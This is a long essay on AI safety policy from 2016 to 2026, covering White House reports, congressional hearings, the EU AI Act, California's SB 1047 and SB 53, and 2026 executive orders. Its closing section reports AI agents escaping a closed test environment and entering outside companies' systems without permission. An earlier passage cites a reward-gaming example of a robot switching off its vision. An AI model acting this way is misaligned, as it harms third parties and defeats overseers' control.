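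The government did hear from safety researchers. One of the workshops dealt with safety and control, and its speakers included Dario Amodei, who was first author on *Concrete Problems* and later became Anthropic's chief executive. In October the National Science and Technology Council quoted the paper's five problems in full, all of which concern a cleaning robot. For example, a robot rewarded for a room without visible mess might switch off its own vision. The council thought AI developers should learn from builders of aircraft, bridges and power plants, who have long experience in showing that a design is safe.

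The paper, published in June, had quickly led to advice about research, but the council still concluded that fears of superintelligence should have little effect on current policy, whether or not they were justified. It cited a survey in which half of the AI researchers thought human-level AI was at least 50% likely by 2040, but called such predictions highly uncertain.

The council's most useful safety proposal was an early-warning system. It had asked researchers what would show that general AI was getting close, and their answers were of three kinds:

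- A single system handles a wide range of loosely defined tasks, such as all the routine cleaning in a house.
- One method replaces several that researchers now use for different purposes.
- Researchers solve a particular technical problem, most often "transfer learning", in which a system trained to translate English into Spanish can use what it learned to translate Chinese into French.

The council recommended that its subcommittee watch for such milestones and report regularly to senior officials, and that companies tell the government when they expected to reach one. The companies were not required to do so. The council also foresaw that competition might make commercial laboratories more secretive, which would make progress harder to follow.

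Felten's office had asked the public for comments in June and received 161. Commenters generally thought that broad regulation of AI research or practice would be inadvisable and that agencies should adapt existing rules instead. The clearest binding rule of that year came from the aviation regulator and covered drones weighing less than 55 pounds. It required a licensed human operator at the controls, who had to keep the drone in sight, below 400 feet and away from people, and could fly only by day. Even this rule relaxed the law, because it allowed widespread commercial flights for the first time. For self-driving cars, the transport department issued guidance with a 15-point safety assessment.

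The government spent about $1.1 billion on unclassified AI research in 2015 and an estimated $1.2 billion in 2016, and the council wanted more. Jason Furman, who chaired the president's Council of Economic Advisers, said his biggest worry about AI was that there was not enough of it. The White House used its strongest language about jobs, calling in a December 2016 follow-up report for "aggressive policy action" to help Americans who lost out to automation.

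MIRI's *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016) called the October report "very promising" because it acknowledged the debate about AI risk and recommended research on long-term challenges. The main complaint about the report came from Bill Hibbard, a scientist at the University of Wisconsin. In *White House OSTP Report Underestimates the Impact of AI* (2016), he objected to its comparison of AI with mobile computing and thought AI's impact would be closer to that of the evolution of the human brain. He suspected that the officials knew this and had played it down to avoid alarming the public. If he was right, their published estimates are a poor guide to what they believed.

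### The first Senate hearing

On November 30, 2016, three weeks after Donald Trump won the presidential election, the Republican senator Ted Cruz chaired a hearing called "The Dawn of Artificial Intelligence". His office's *Sen. Cruz Chairs First Congressional Hearing on Artificial Intelligence* describes it as the first hearing in Congress solely about AI. Inverse, an online magazine, reported that the main question was what to do if machines suddenly displaced a whole occupation.

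The witnesses came from the same circle as the participants in the White House workshops. The Computing Research Association's summary, *Senate Committee Examines the “Dawn of Artificial Intelligence”* (2016), lists Andrew Moore of Carnegie Mellon, who had also spoken at the safety workshop. Another witness, Microsoft research director Eric Horvitz, stated in *Reflections on the Status and Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016) that he was also co-chair of the Partnership on AI.

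Brockman asked senators for more basic research money, public contests to measure progress, and closer contact between companies and government, concluding that "the best way to ensure a good future is to invent it." He did not ask for a safety law, although he had an unusually good opportunity to do so and his laboratory existed because its founders worried about safety. He told senators to consider safety early, because engineers had added security to the internet as an afterthought and this was still causing problems. But his only safety recommendation was for regular meetings at which officials would explain what they needed to know about AI's progress.

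Brockman also testified that South Korea had announced a billion-dollar AI fund and that Chinese teams had won the top categories in an image-recognition competition. South Korea had announced the fund because of AlphaGo, and eight months later Brockman cited it as a reason for the US government to spend more.

### What lasted after January 2017

The council published its main report only 100 days before Trump took office. John Holdren and Megan Smith, who had signed it, left office with President Obama. The report recommended that officials watch for AI milestones, but no statute required their successors to do so.

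The new administration remained interested in AI and emphasised national leadership. Under the heading "AI for American Innovation", the White House's *Artificial Intelligence for the American People*, as it stood in January 2020, credits long-term investment in fundamental research for America's lead in AI. It also features a White House summit on AI for American industry. Obama's officials had also wanted more research, faster adoption and few new rules, so the change was smaller than it may appear. Federal support for AI research had backers in both parties and survived the change of president more easily than the discussion of long-term risk did.

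The private institutions lasted better. The Berkeley centre, the Partnership on AI and OpenAI all continued, and Altman and the Berkeley centre's founder, Stuart Russell, testified to Congress in 2023. Open Philanthropy became the field's largest donor and now operates as Coefficient Giving. This fits Downs's prediction that institutions outlast the attention that created them, although these depended on donors and companies rather than a law. That left them vulnerable to losing support. Farquhar warned that a "funding cliff" was possible in 2018, when most of the first academic grants would end, and Oxford closed the Future of Humanity Institute in 2024.

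### Did anyone have a regulation to propose?

The records partly support the view that a policy window opened in these years for philanthropy and research but not for regulation. AlphaGo did open a window for research spending in South Korea. Philanthropists had begun funding safety work more than a year before AlphaGo, so they did not need it to get started. Hardly anyone tried to pass regulation, so it is difficult to say whether a serious attempt would have failed.

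The AI safety field made little effort to influence policy. By Farquhar's figures, it spent $1.5 million on all strategy work in 2016. That money paid mostly for research into long-term questions, which produced little guidance for policymakers. Organisations avoided public campaigns because they feared presenting the issue badly. Daniel Dewey, who ran Open Philanthropy's AI programme, said in a 2017 talk, *Potential Risks from Advanced AI*, that his colleagues had historically given less attention to how governments and other powerful actors might respond to advanced AI. The Asilomar principles called for strict safety measures on AI systems that improve themselves, but did not specify any agency, test or penalty.

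This was partly deliberate. Karnofsky thought that regulating AI in 2016 would probably be unhelpful or even harmful, because existing systems did a lot of good and posed few risks, and rules might drive research underground or abroad. He worried that paying people to discuss the misuse of AI would give them an incentive to draw attention to it, which would make premature regulation more likely. He was willing to fund independent analysis of when government should act, even if it only made the case against acting for the foreseeable future. He also feared that talk of regulation would turn AI researchers, whom the field needed, against the subject of safety.

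Some proposals did exist. In spring 2016 the lawyer Matthew Scherer published a plan for a federal agency that would certify AI systems as safe. Companies with a certificate would face limited liability for any harm their systems caused, and those without one would face strict liability, meaning they would have to pay even if they had not been careless. In February 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to propose rules for robots, including a register of advanced robots and a European agency for robotics and AI. A committee had begun that work in early 2015, before AlphaGo played Lee. The Commission did not have to comply, and it did not set up the agency.

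There were drafts, and at least Scherer's contained a real mechanism, but Washington lacked a policy entrepreneur to promote them. Open Philanthropy had money and OpenAI took part in the Senate hearing, but neither wanted a regulator. Scherer's plan might well have failed even with their support, given the public comments and the incoming administration. But the people most worried about AI in 2016 still thought they had time, and they chose to use it for research.

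## What official acts show about ChatGPT and its aftermath

OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, and it had more than a million users within five days, according to TIME (2023). OpenAI reported that GPT-4, released in March 2023, scored around the top tenth of test-takers on a simulated bar exam, while the model behind the first ChatGPT had scored around the bottom tenth. Anyone in government could now try the technology in a browser instead of relying on an expert's description.

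In 2016 hardly anyone had promoted a regulation. Within a year of ChatGPT's release, governments were announcing measures on advanced AI every few months. Not all of them were new:

| Date | Official act | How new was it? |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Seven American companies make voluntary safety commitments to the White House | Partly existing company practice |
| October 2023 | President Biden signs Executive Order 14110 | A new reporting duty, resting on a 1950 law; other parts already under way |
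| November 2023 | 28 countries and the European Union (EU) sign the Bletchley Declaration | New |
| November 2023 | Britain and the United States announce AI safety institutes | New bodies; a proposal for similar work dates from 2021 |
| August 2024 | The EU's AI Act enters into force | Proposed in 2021, with major additions in 2022 and 2023 |

### The letters and the Senate hearings

Eight days after GPT-4's release, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking laboratories to stop training more powerful systems for at least six months. Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and more than 1,000 others signed it early on, and *High Anx-AI-ety* puts the eventual total at nearly 34,000. No leading laboratory paused. The letter's proposals for governments, which got much less attention, included creating a regulator, tracking the most capable systems and the largest computing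 clusters, introducing watermarks for AI-generated material, and funding safety research.

On May 30 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, like preventing nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had not signed the pause letter, but they signed this statement, which did not commit them to stop building AI. Michie had already given the Serbelloni participants Jack Good's version of the warning in 1972.

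The best-known Senate hearing took place on May 16. Senator Richard Blumenthal opened it with a recording of an AI imitation of his voice reading remarks that ChatGPT had written. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, then asked for a federal agency to license the most capable models. In 2016, his colleague Greg Brockman had asked senators only for regular meetings. Altman's proposal resembled Matthew Scherer's 2016 plan for a certification agency, though certification would have been voluntary under Scherer's plan.

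In September, Blumenthal and the Republican senator Josh Hawley published an outline of a licensing law, which Congress never passed. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, found "vanishingly little progress" in federal legislation during these years.

### The White House

The White House got quicker results by asking companies for voluntary commitments. In July 2023 seven companies promised to let outsiders test their models before release, to guard the models against theft and to develop ways of labelling AI-generated material. OpenAI had hired outside experts to test GPT-4 before then, so some of these promises described what companies were already doing. Anthony Aguirre, who had organised the pause letter, told Axios that the commitments were "not nearly up to the task" (*The great AI "pause" that wasn't*, 2023).

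Biden's executive order went further and required developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results with the government, which had never had such a power over AI. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets presidents direct industry for national defence. The requirement applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, a threshold that probably no model then in use had reached.

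Much of the rest began before ChatGPT. Congress had told the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the government's standards agency, to write a voluntary guide to managing AI risks. NIST drafted most of it before ChatGPT's release and published it in January 2023. The White House had published principles on AI and civil rights in October 2022. Officials therefore had material ready on discrimination and privacy, but less on frontier models.

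### Europe's head start

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, as *Taxonomy to Regulation* (2024) recounts. The proposal sorted uses of AI by risk. A program that ranked job applicants, for example, would face strict rules because a mistake could deny someone a job. Sorting by use suited programs with one purpose, but a model like the one behind ChatGPT can rank applicants, write software and give medical advice.

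EU officials were considering rules for general-purpose AI before ChatGPT's release. The Future of Life Institute had been asking them since 2021 to cover such systems in the AI Act. Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, French EU Council Presidency defines requirements for general purpose systems* reports that member states discussed a French draft on these systems on May 17, 2022. The Council, which represents the member states, adopted its position on December 6, six days after ChatGPT's release. According to EPRS's *Parliament's negotiating position on the artificial intelligence act* (2023), that position included some requirements for general-purpose AI, which the Council could not have worked out in six days.

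But these drafts were much weaker than the final law. According to a negotiating paper from the Council of the EU, the member states wanted to regulate general-purpose systems because someone might use them for a high-risk task. In June 2023 the European Parliament instead proposed separate duties for the makers of "foundation models", the large models on which companies build many products.

The final Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its developer trained it with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of Biden's threshold, as *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) explains. Developers of such models must deal with dangers including loss of human control. The 2022 drafts had no such tier. This only partly supports Kingdon's theory, because the category existed before ChatGPT but negotiators added the strictest duties afterwards.

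The same rise in belief also led some European governments to try to protect foundation models as an industry that Europe might lose. *Comparative Global AI Regulation* (2024) records that French President Emmanuel Macron openly lobbied for exemptions for open-source developers such as Mistral, a new Paris company. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy proposed replacing binding rules for foundation models with codes of conduct, but the proposal failed.

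### Britain and the Bletchley summit

Britain changed direction fastest. In March 2023 its government published a policy paper that promised no new AI law or regulator. In April it announced £100 million for a taskforce to help the country build and adopt safe AI models, so the money was partly for industry. In May the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, met Altman, Anthropic's Dario Amodei and DeepMind's Demis Hassabis, and the official summary mentioned "existential threats". According to a legal commentary on the blog Inforrm, such claims seemed to have "jolted" Sunak into action. In June the government chose Ian Hogarth, an investor who had recently called for slowing the race to build superhuman AI, to run the taskforce.

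By November the taskforce had become the AI Safety Institute, which tests advanced models for dangerous abilities. Sunak's government could set up the institute quickly because it had already committed the money, though for a somewhat different purpose. The idea was also available, because the researchers Jess Whittlestone and Jack Clark had proposed in 2021 that governments build their own capacity to measure and monitor AI systems.

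Sunak announced the institute at a summit at Bletchley Park. Countries including China signed a non-binding declaration there recognizing that advanced AI could cause catastrophic harm. At a follow-up summit in Seoul in 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish plans for handling severe risks.

In London that same week, the American vice president, Kamala Harris, announced a US institute. In a speech that the AI Now Institute quotes at length, she called existential threats profound but argued that AI was already causing harms that feel existential to those who suffer them. Sunak and Harris had similarly high opinions of AI's capabilities but disagreed about which of its dangers deserved attention.

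### Safety money before and after

Before ChatGPT, no government had a body devoted mainly to testing the most capable models for dangerous abilities, so public spending on such testing was close to nothing. Britain's £100 million (about $125 million) was more than ten times what Farquhar had forecast for the whole AI safety field in 2017. The US Congress allowed the American institute up to $10 million for 2024, although most of the leading developers were American. Canada promised its own institute C$50 million over five years.

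Private funding shows no comparable jump. Open Philanthropy gave $55 million in 2019 to start a centre for technology and security policy at Georgetown University, and its AI safety grants in 2023 came to roughly $50 million. The FTX Future Fund had planned to give at least $100 million in 2022 to AI safety and other long-term causes, but it collapsed with the cryptocurrency exchange FTX in November 2022, the month ChatGPT was released. Private funding may therefore have fallen just as officials became interested. Techdirt's *2023*, a hostile review of the year, mentions half a billion dollars of funding for "AI Existential Safety", but a single total can't show whether giving rose after ChatGPT.

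In the years around AlphaGo, donors acted first and governments hardly followed. In 2023, governments supplied most of the new money, and donors contributed mainly through the people and ideas they had already funded.

### Was it the products or the advocates?

Officials, critics and campaigners disagree about what changed minds in 2023. *Risks and Opportunities of Open-Source Generative AI* (2024) credits ChatGPT's launch and rapid adoption with drawing policymakers' attention to general-purpose AI. Some of the dates support this. Ted Lieu, the congressman who later proposed a kill switch, wrote in a January 2023 article that AI "freaks me out", two months before the pause letter.

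*Biden signing new AI order* (Boak and O'Brien, 2023) has the best evidence about Biden's view of AI. Bruce Reed, the deputy chief of staff, said Biden was "as impressed and alarmed as anyone" after seeing fake images of himself and his dog, and hearing how software could copy a voice from three seconds of sound. Biden also watched a *Mission: Impossible* film in which a rogue AI sinks a submarine, and Reed thought it gave Biden more to worry about. Biden questioned technology executives, scientists and civil rights campaigners in meetings that ran late. Reed worked for Biden and wanted him to look engaged, but the details fit the order, which required the Commerce Department to write guidance on watermarks.

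The order also required companies to report safety tests on models larger than any then in use, which concern about fake voices doesn't explain. To write that requirement, officials needed someone to tell them what future models might do. A Daily Beast article hostile to these advocates says that the RAND Corporation, a research institute, heavily shaped the order and had accepted $25 million from Open Philanthropy. A Politico investigation, summarised in Lazzaro (2023), found that Open Philanthropy was paying more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. The order also covered several items on the pause letter's neglected list, including large computing clusters and watermarks. These ideas were circulating widely, so the overlap doesn't prove that anyone copied them from the letter.

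The advocates have a stronger claim in Britain. Leicht's *AI Safety Policy Can't Go On Like This* attributes the summit and the British institute to Sunak's repeated meetings with prominent safety advocates. Politicians knew they didn't understand AI and welcomed experts who could explain it, and those experts delivered their warnings along with the explanation. In Brussels, twelve members of the European Parliament who were working on the AI Act cited the pause letter in April 2023 when they called for a world summit on AI.

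Axios credits the letter with making it normal to express deep fears about AI. Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of the AI company Inflection, told Axios that its writers had damaged their standing with developers, whose cooperation they needed. Both claims could be true, since a letter can reassure worried politicians and also annoy engineers. *Setting the AI Agenda* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2024) examined opinion articles in leading Swedish newspapers and found preliminary evidence that academics were leading the debate while politicians stayed fairly quiet.

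In 2025 David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, accused Open Philanthropy of using "propaganda money" to turn Americans against AI (Fortune, 2025). As evidence he cited polling in which 83% of people in China thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, against 39% in the United States. But an Ipsos poll from late 2021, a year before ChatGPT, had found 78% and 35%. The gap was almost as wide before the campaign he blamed had reached most voters, and American opinion had since become slightly more favourable.

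Comparing periods and countries is a better way to judge ChatGPT's effect on policy than asking the participants. In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute organised an open letter on AI safety, whose signatories included Hawking and Musk, but the White House decided the following year that such worries should hardly affect policy. When advocates gave a similar warning in 2023, officials took it much more seriously, probably because of products like ChatGPT. But officials in London, Washington and Brussels were using the same products and adopted quite different measures, depending on which drafts, laws and advisers each government already had.

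### California vetoes a safety bill

By 2024, the companies that had asked for regulation were facing a bill, SB 1047, by the California state senator Scott Wiener. It covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost of more than $100 million. Developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan, be able to shut a model down, and hire outside auditors. The state could have sued developers that violated the requirements.

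OpenAI opposed the bill in August 2024, fifteen months after Altman told the Senate that regulation was "essential". Anthropic criticised an early version, then wrote that the benefits of an amended one "likely outweigh its costs", though it said it was not certain. Eight Democratic members of Congress wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that they feared for California's "innovation economy". The AI Now Institute attributes the bill's defeat mainly to this pressure.

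Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024. He wrote that it could give the public a "false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous as the expensive ones it covered. Whatever his motives, someone who believed AI was dangerous could make this argument. Some other Democrats did doubt the danger. Lieu, by then a leader of the House's AI task force, said in 2024 that he would need to know what specific harm a law was meant to prevent.

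### Trump, DeepSeek and Paris

Trump revoked Biden's order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office, because the presidency had changed parties. The Republican platform had promised the repeal in July 2024, so it was not a reaction to R1, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released on the same day as the repeal. R1 came close to OpenAI's best public reasoning model, and anyone could download it. Trump remained confident in AI. On January 21 he stood beside Altman to announce a plan by OpenAI and its partners to invest up to $500 billion in data centres.

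R1 did change beliefs, though mainly about who was ahead. A week after R1's release, the chipmaker Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value in a day, as investors wondered whether good models needed so many of its chips. Trump called R1 a "wake-up call" for American industry, the phrase South Korea's president had used about AlphaGo. Congress treated DeepSeek as a security threat, and in June two members introduced a bill to keep Chinese models out of the US government. R1 also gave opponents of regulation a good example, because a rule that slowed American companies would now seem to help a specific Chinese rival. Supporters of chip export controls cited R1 to argue for tightening them.

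In February 2025 France hosted the successor to the Bletchley summit. The French had already replaced "Safety" with "Action" in the summit's name in 2024, before Trump's election. Vice President JD Vance told the delegates in Paris that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. Macron promoted French nuclear power for data centres with the slogan "plug, baby, plug". The United States and Britain declined to sign the final statement. That month the European Commission withdrew a planned law on liability for harm caused by AI. The AI Now Institute sees the withdrawal as part of a wider European move towards deregulation.

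Leicht thought that world leaders at the Paris summit had partly recognized AI's importance but were "very much not drawing safetyist conclusions from that insight". The leaders' expectations of AI were rising, and they wanted a share of the benefits. The summit therefore counts against the idea that governments will become more cautious once they understand how powerful AI may be.

Sunak supported testing without a new law in 2023, and he still did in November 2025. Olson (2025), in *ChatGPT Has Been Handed the Right to Self-Rule*, reports him saying that month that "the right thing to do here is not to regulate", and describes this as a considerable softening. But he had already said, a week before the Bletchley summit, that Britain would not "rush to regulate".

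### GPT-5

OpenAI's release of GPT-5 in August 2025 did lower opinions of AI. After more than two years of anticipation, people expected a large advance, but many users and commentators found the model only somewhat better than what they already had. Sacks wrote that predictions of a rapid takeoff to superhuman AI had been wrong. Measured progress continued, however, and the evaluation group METR estimated that GPT-5 had a 50% chance of completing software tasks that take a skilled person a little over two hours, a longer time than for any model it had tested before.

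No major official act of 2025 clearly followed from this disappointment. The campaign to block state AI laws had started months earlier, and California passed a safety law within weeks. GPT-5 may have made it easier to dismiss warnings in private, but the timing does not allow it a large role:

| Event | Did belief in AI's capability fall? | Main influences |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 veto, September 2024 | No | Industry lobbying and fear for California's economy |
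| Revocation of Biden's order, January 2025 | No | Change of party |
| DeepSeek's R1, January 2025 | No, but confidence in America's lead did | Rivalry with China |
| Paris summit, February 2025 | No | Competition for investment; change of party in Washington |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | Yes, for many people | No clear effect on policy |
| Attempts to block state laws, May to December 2025 | No | Industry lobbying, rivalry with China and divisions among Republicans |

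### The fight over state laws

With little coming from Congress, states began to regulate AI themselves. The industry and its allies turned to pre-emption, a federal law or order that blocks states from making or enforcing their own rules. In May 2025 the House passed, by a single vote, a budget bill that included a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation. The Senate changed the penalty so that states breaking the moratorium would lose federal broadband money. According to Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI*, a group funded by Meta planned to spend at least $1 million on ads supporting the moratorium.

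In the week of that lobbying, a House committee on China held a hearing where members discussed extreme risks more seriously than Transformer had seen before. Jill Tokuda, a Democrat, took up a witness's argument that superintelligence was one of the largest existential threats. Dusty Johnson, a Republican, suspected that the testimony had "scared the hell out of" many of his colleagues. Congress came close to stopping states from regulating AI while its members were becoming more impressed by it, which supports the prediction that a policy window can close while belief in AI capability is still rising.

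The moratorium failed because Republicans were divided over it. Senators Marsha Blackburn, Josh Hawley and Rand Paul opposed it, as did Sarah Huckabee Sanders, the governor of Arkansas. Blackburn wanted to protect children online and musicians whose voices AI could copy, and others objected to the federal government overriding the states. On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision. The margin overstates the opposition, because Ted Cruz, the moratorium's leading supporter, also voted to remove it after a compromise with Blackburn collapsed. As in Granovetter's model, people joined the winning side when they saw what others were doing.

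Amba Kak, co-executive director of the AI Now Institute, saw a broader coalition for regulation forming, but said it was "easy for all of us to agree on what we don't want". Few of the coalition's members had joined out of concern about extreme risk.

The industry then prepared for a longer campaign. Transformer's *The GOP consultancy at the heart of the industry's AI fight* describes Leading the Future, a network of political fundraising groups backed by Brockman and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. Brockman, who had told senators in 2016 to consider safety early, was helping to fund a campaign against AI laws nine years later. Congressional leaders tried and failed to add pre-emption to the annual defence bill. On December 11 Trump signed an executive order that created a Justice Department team to sue states over their AI laws and threatened to withhold broadband money from those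 states. He argued that companies could not beat China while obeying fifty sets of rules. An executive order can't cancel a state law, so the state laws stayed in force.

### Was the window too small?

Leicht had argued in December 2024 that the policy window was too small for safety advocates' ambitions. It opened before AI could do most of the harm they feared, so they had to persuade politicians by describing future models, and people remembered the most alarming descriptions. Some officials came to think AI-assisted biological weapons were more imminent than the evidence justified. When later tests suggested that the current risk was limited, the advocates lost credibility.

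The next difficulty was that a law against future disasters gives companies new paperwork immediately but makes nobody's life noticeably better that year. Opponents organised and stayed organised for the next bill. Advocates also needed allies. In Europe they ended up defending the whole AI Act to save its rules on general-purpose models, and in California the actors' union joined them in supporting SB 1047. After the Paris summit, Leicht added that politicians now associated AI safety with Biden, though Democrats had not made it a priority.

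Leicht would have used the window mainly to build and protect the institutes, which had few opponents and could advise governments when the dangers became more concrete. He concedes that this argument is weaker if AI's abilities jump suddenly, without smaller accidents as warnings, because the early window might then have been the only one.

This account of the executive order and SB 1047 is persuasive, but the claim that the policy window was "too small" is hard to test. Leicht judged the window's size by the policies that resulted, so a different strategy might have made the same window look larger. His preferred institutions were also vulnerable for reasons unrelated to overambitious laws. Congress never gave the American institute its own statute, so whoever ran the Commerce Department could decide its future.

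### What survived

Both institutes outlasted the governments that founded them. In February 2025 the British institute became the AI Security Institute and dropped its work on bias to focus on crime and national security. That summer it launched a £15 million fund for research on keeping AI systems under human control. In June the American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, attacked regulation when he announced the new name, but the centre kept testing models for cyber and biological dangers and began evaluating Chinese models such as DeepSeek's. This fits Downs's prediction that institutions outlast attention to an issue, though both institutes survived by giving up some of their original purpose.

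The AI Now Institute has a different criticism of the AI safety institutes. Companies took part voluntarily and helped to set the testing standards, which it argues brought government closer to the industry the institutes were supposed to check. Sunak thought voluntary testing was working well. Whichever view is right, it is still unclear what would happen if a company refused to cooperate.

California is the clearest exception to Leicht's account. After the Paris summit, he advised safety advocates not to prepare for another fight like SB 1047, because a victory would tie them to unpopular laws. Wiener tried again anyway with SB 53, which he shaped using a report from experts Newsom had asked for recommendations when he vetoed SB 1047. Newsom signed the new bill on September 29, 2025, exactly a year after the veto.

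SB 53 makes large developers publish their plans for handling catastrophic risks, report serious safety incidents to the state and protect employees who raise concerns. It omits SB 1047's requirements for audits and a shutdown capability, and caps fines at $1 million per violation. Anthropic endorsed SB 53. Wiener succeeded partly by asking for less, as Leicht might have recommended, but he also had a draft and a group of supporters from the failed bill, and the governor had promised to return to the subject. New York adopted a similar law in December.

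The EU's rules for general-purpose models have lasted best. They began to apply in August 2025, and the Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce them on August 2, 2026. The office can demand documents, examine models and order companies to reduce risks (Wilson Sonsini, 2026). It can fine them up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office sent its first formal requests on August 24, with extra questions for developers of models that pose systemic risk.

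The older part of the Act, its rules for high-risk uses, has been delayed. In November 2025 the Commission proposed amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI, which entered into force on July 27, 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reports that the amendments postponed the high-risk rules until December 2027, and until August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The law firm Cooley attributes the delay to complaints from industry and member states and to a lack of technical standards that companies could follow. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and objects that the Omnibus delayed those demands without fixing them.

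The EU delayed the rules it had proposed in 2021 but kept its timetable for the rules it wrote largely after ChatGPT's release. Missing standards explain part of the difference. Politics may explain some of the rest, because the high-risk rules affect thousands of European businesses, while the strictest rules for models affect a handful of companies, most of them American. The Omnibus also added a ban on AI systems that create sexual images of people without their consent, which takes effect in December 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act* page.

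Enforcement of the EU AI Act is still at an early stage. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reports that the unit responsible for evaluating models had 36 staff when its powers took effect. They have to decide whether some of the world's richest companies have understood the risks of their own models.

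## What news reports and company statements show about 2026

The United States entered 2026 without a federal law on advanced AI, though members of Congress had drafted bills. One of these, the AI Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in autumn 2025, would make developers submit their most advanced models for testing before deployment (Knapp, *Congress needs an AI framework now*, 2026). On March 27, Senator Maria Cantwell, the top Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, said she was committed to developing a federal standard. *Cantwell signals openness on AI framework* (2026), a newsletter article on Representative Ted Lieu's office website, described her statement as the first credible sign that the two parties could negotiate.

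### Mythos

On April 7 Anthropic revealed that its unreleased model Claude Mythos could find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed in widely used software for nearly two decades. Anthropic let only selected customers use the model. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, the announcement jolted the Trump administration into acting as the industry's gatekeeper, a role no administration had taken before.

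Nine days later a House subcommittee held a roundtable with AI executives and academics. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), an article on the website of Representative Dave Min's office, records how members reacted. Eli Crane, a Republican and former Navy SEAL, asked the panel whether "we might be simultaneously engineering our own destruction". Another Republican, Eric Burlison, compared one company's automated factories to Star Trek and asked what congressional districts should do to attract AI businesses. Maxwell Frost, the subcommittee's top Democrat, had no faith that Congress would adopt sensible rules in time. Members also raised AI-generated sexual images, federal workers putting sensitive data into chatbots, and AI's energy use.

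At the same meeting, some members were frightened by what AI could do and others wanted more of it in their districts. Robert Atkinson, who founded a technology think tank, told them he didn't think AI would "kill us", but he still wanted the government to fund safety research seriously. Members could accept that request without believing that AI would cause human extinction.

The executive branch moved faster than Congress. GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House* reports that in May the three companies agreed to let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation test early versions of their models before release. The center was called the American AI safety institute until the administration renamed it a year earlier. If Trump's officials had closed it in 2025, they would have had to find other testers when Mythos alarmed them.

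### An executive order, shelved and revived

In late May the White House was ready to sign an order on advanced AI and had invited company heads to the ceremony. It cancelled the signing after a night of pressure from Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks, according to *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026). Sacks reportedly dismissed the draft as "just something doomers wanted". Trump said he did not want a "blocker" to America's lead over China.

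On June 2 Trump signed a nearly identical order. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), tells agencies to set up a classified process for measuring how well models can carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency then decides which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, down from 90 days in the May draft. The order states that nothing in this part authorises a mandatory licence or approval for new models.

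The order's binding parts apply to the government itself. For example, the cybersecurity agency had 30 days to issue compulsory directives on defending civilian federal systems, and the Treasury had to form a clearinghouse to coordinate repairs of software flaws. The order treats AI almost entirely as a cybersecurity matter and does not mention loss of control. Officials had concluded from Mythos that AI was a cybersecurity danger, and they responded to that danger.

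Senator Bernie Sanders complained that the order was voluntary and did almost nothing to protect Americans. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, called the voluntary label a fiction and worried that such an open-ended order could give officials more ways to control AI development.

Events that summer partly supported Thierer. Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that Anthropic had to suspend its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls. OpenAI delayed the full release of GPT-5.6 and split it into restricted tiers after officials judged it similarly capable. This was the year's most forceful federal action on frontier models. Officials took it without a new safety law, and Nolan found few rules or explanations behind it.

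The testing framework was hard to judge for the same reason. A White House official said agencies had finished it by the August 1 deadline, but a month later only a handful of companies had seen even its outline. LaCasse (2026) reports in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* that more than two dozen advocates from the left and right asked for its release and that the non-profit Protect Democracy sued to obtain it.

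### The FRONTIER Act and the summer's incidents

On June 4, two days after Trump signed the order, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a 269-page draft of a general AI law. It would have forced the most powerful laboratories to open up their models and blocked states from regulating AI development for three years, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). The same day, Anthropic became the first leading laboratory to call explicitly for an international mechanism to pause AI development. It disclosed that Claude now wrote more than 80% of its internal code, and warned that AI might soon build its own successors with little human oversight.

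On July 21 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a closed test environment and broken into at least two outside companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Anthropic then checked its own tests and found three cases in which Claude models had entered other organisations' systems without permission, and it later reported a fourth. Meta disclosed an incident in August.

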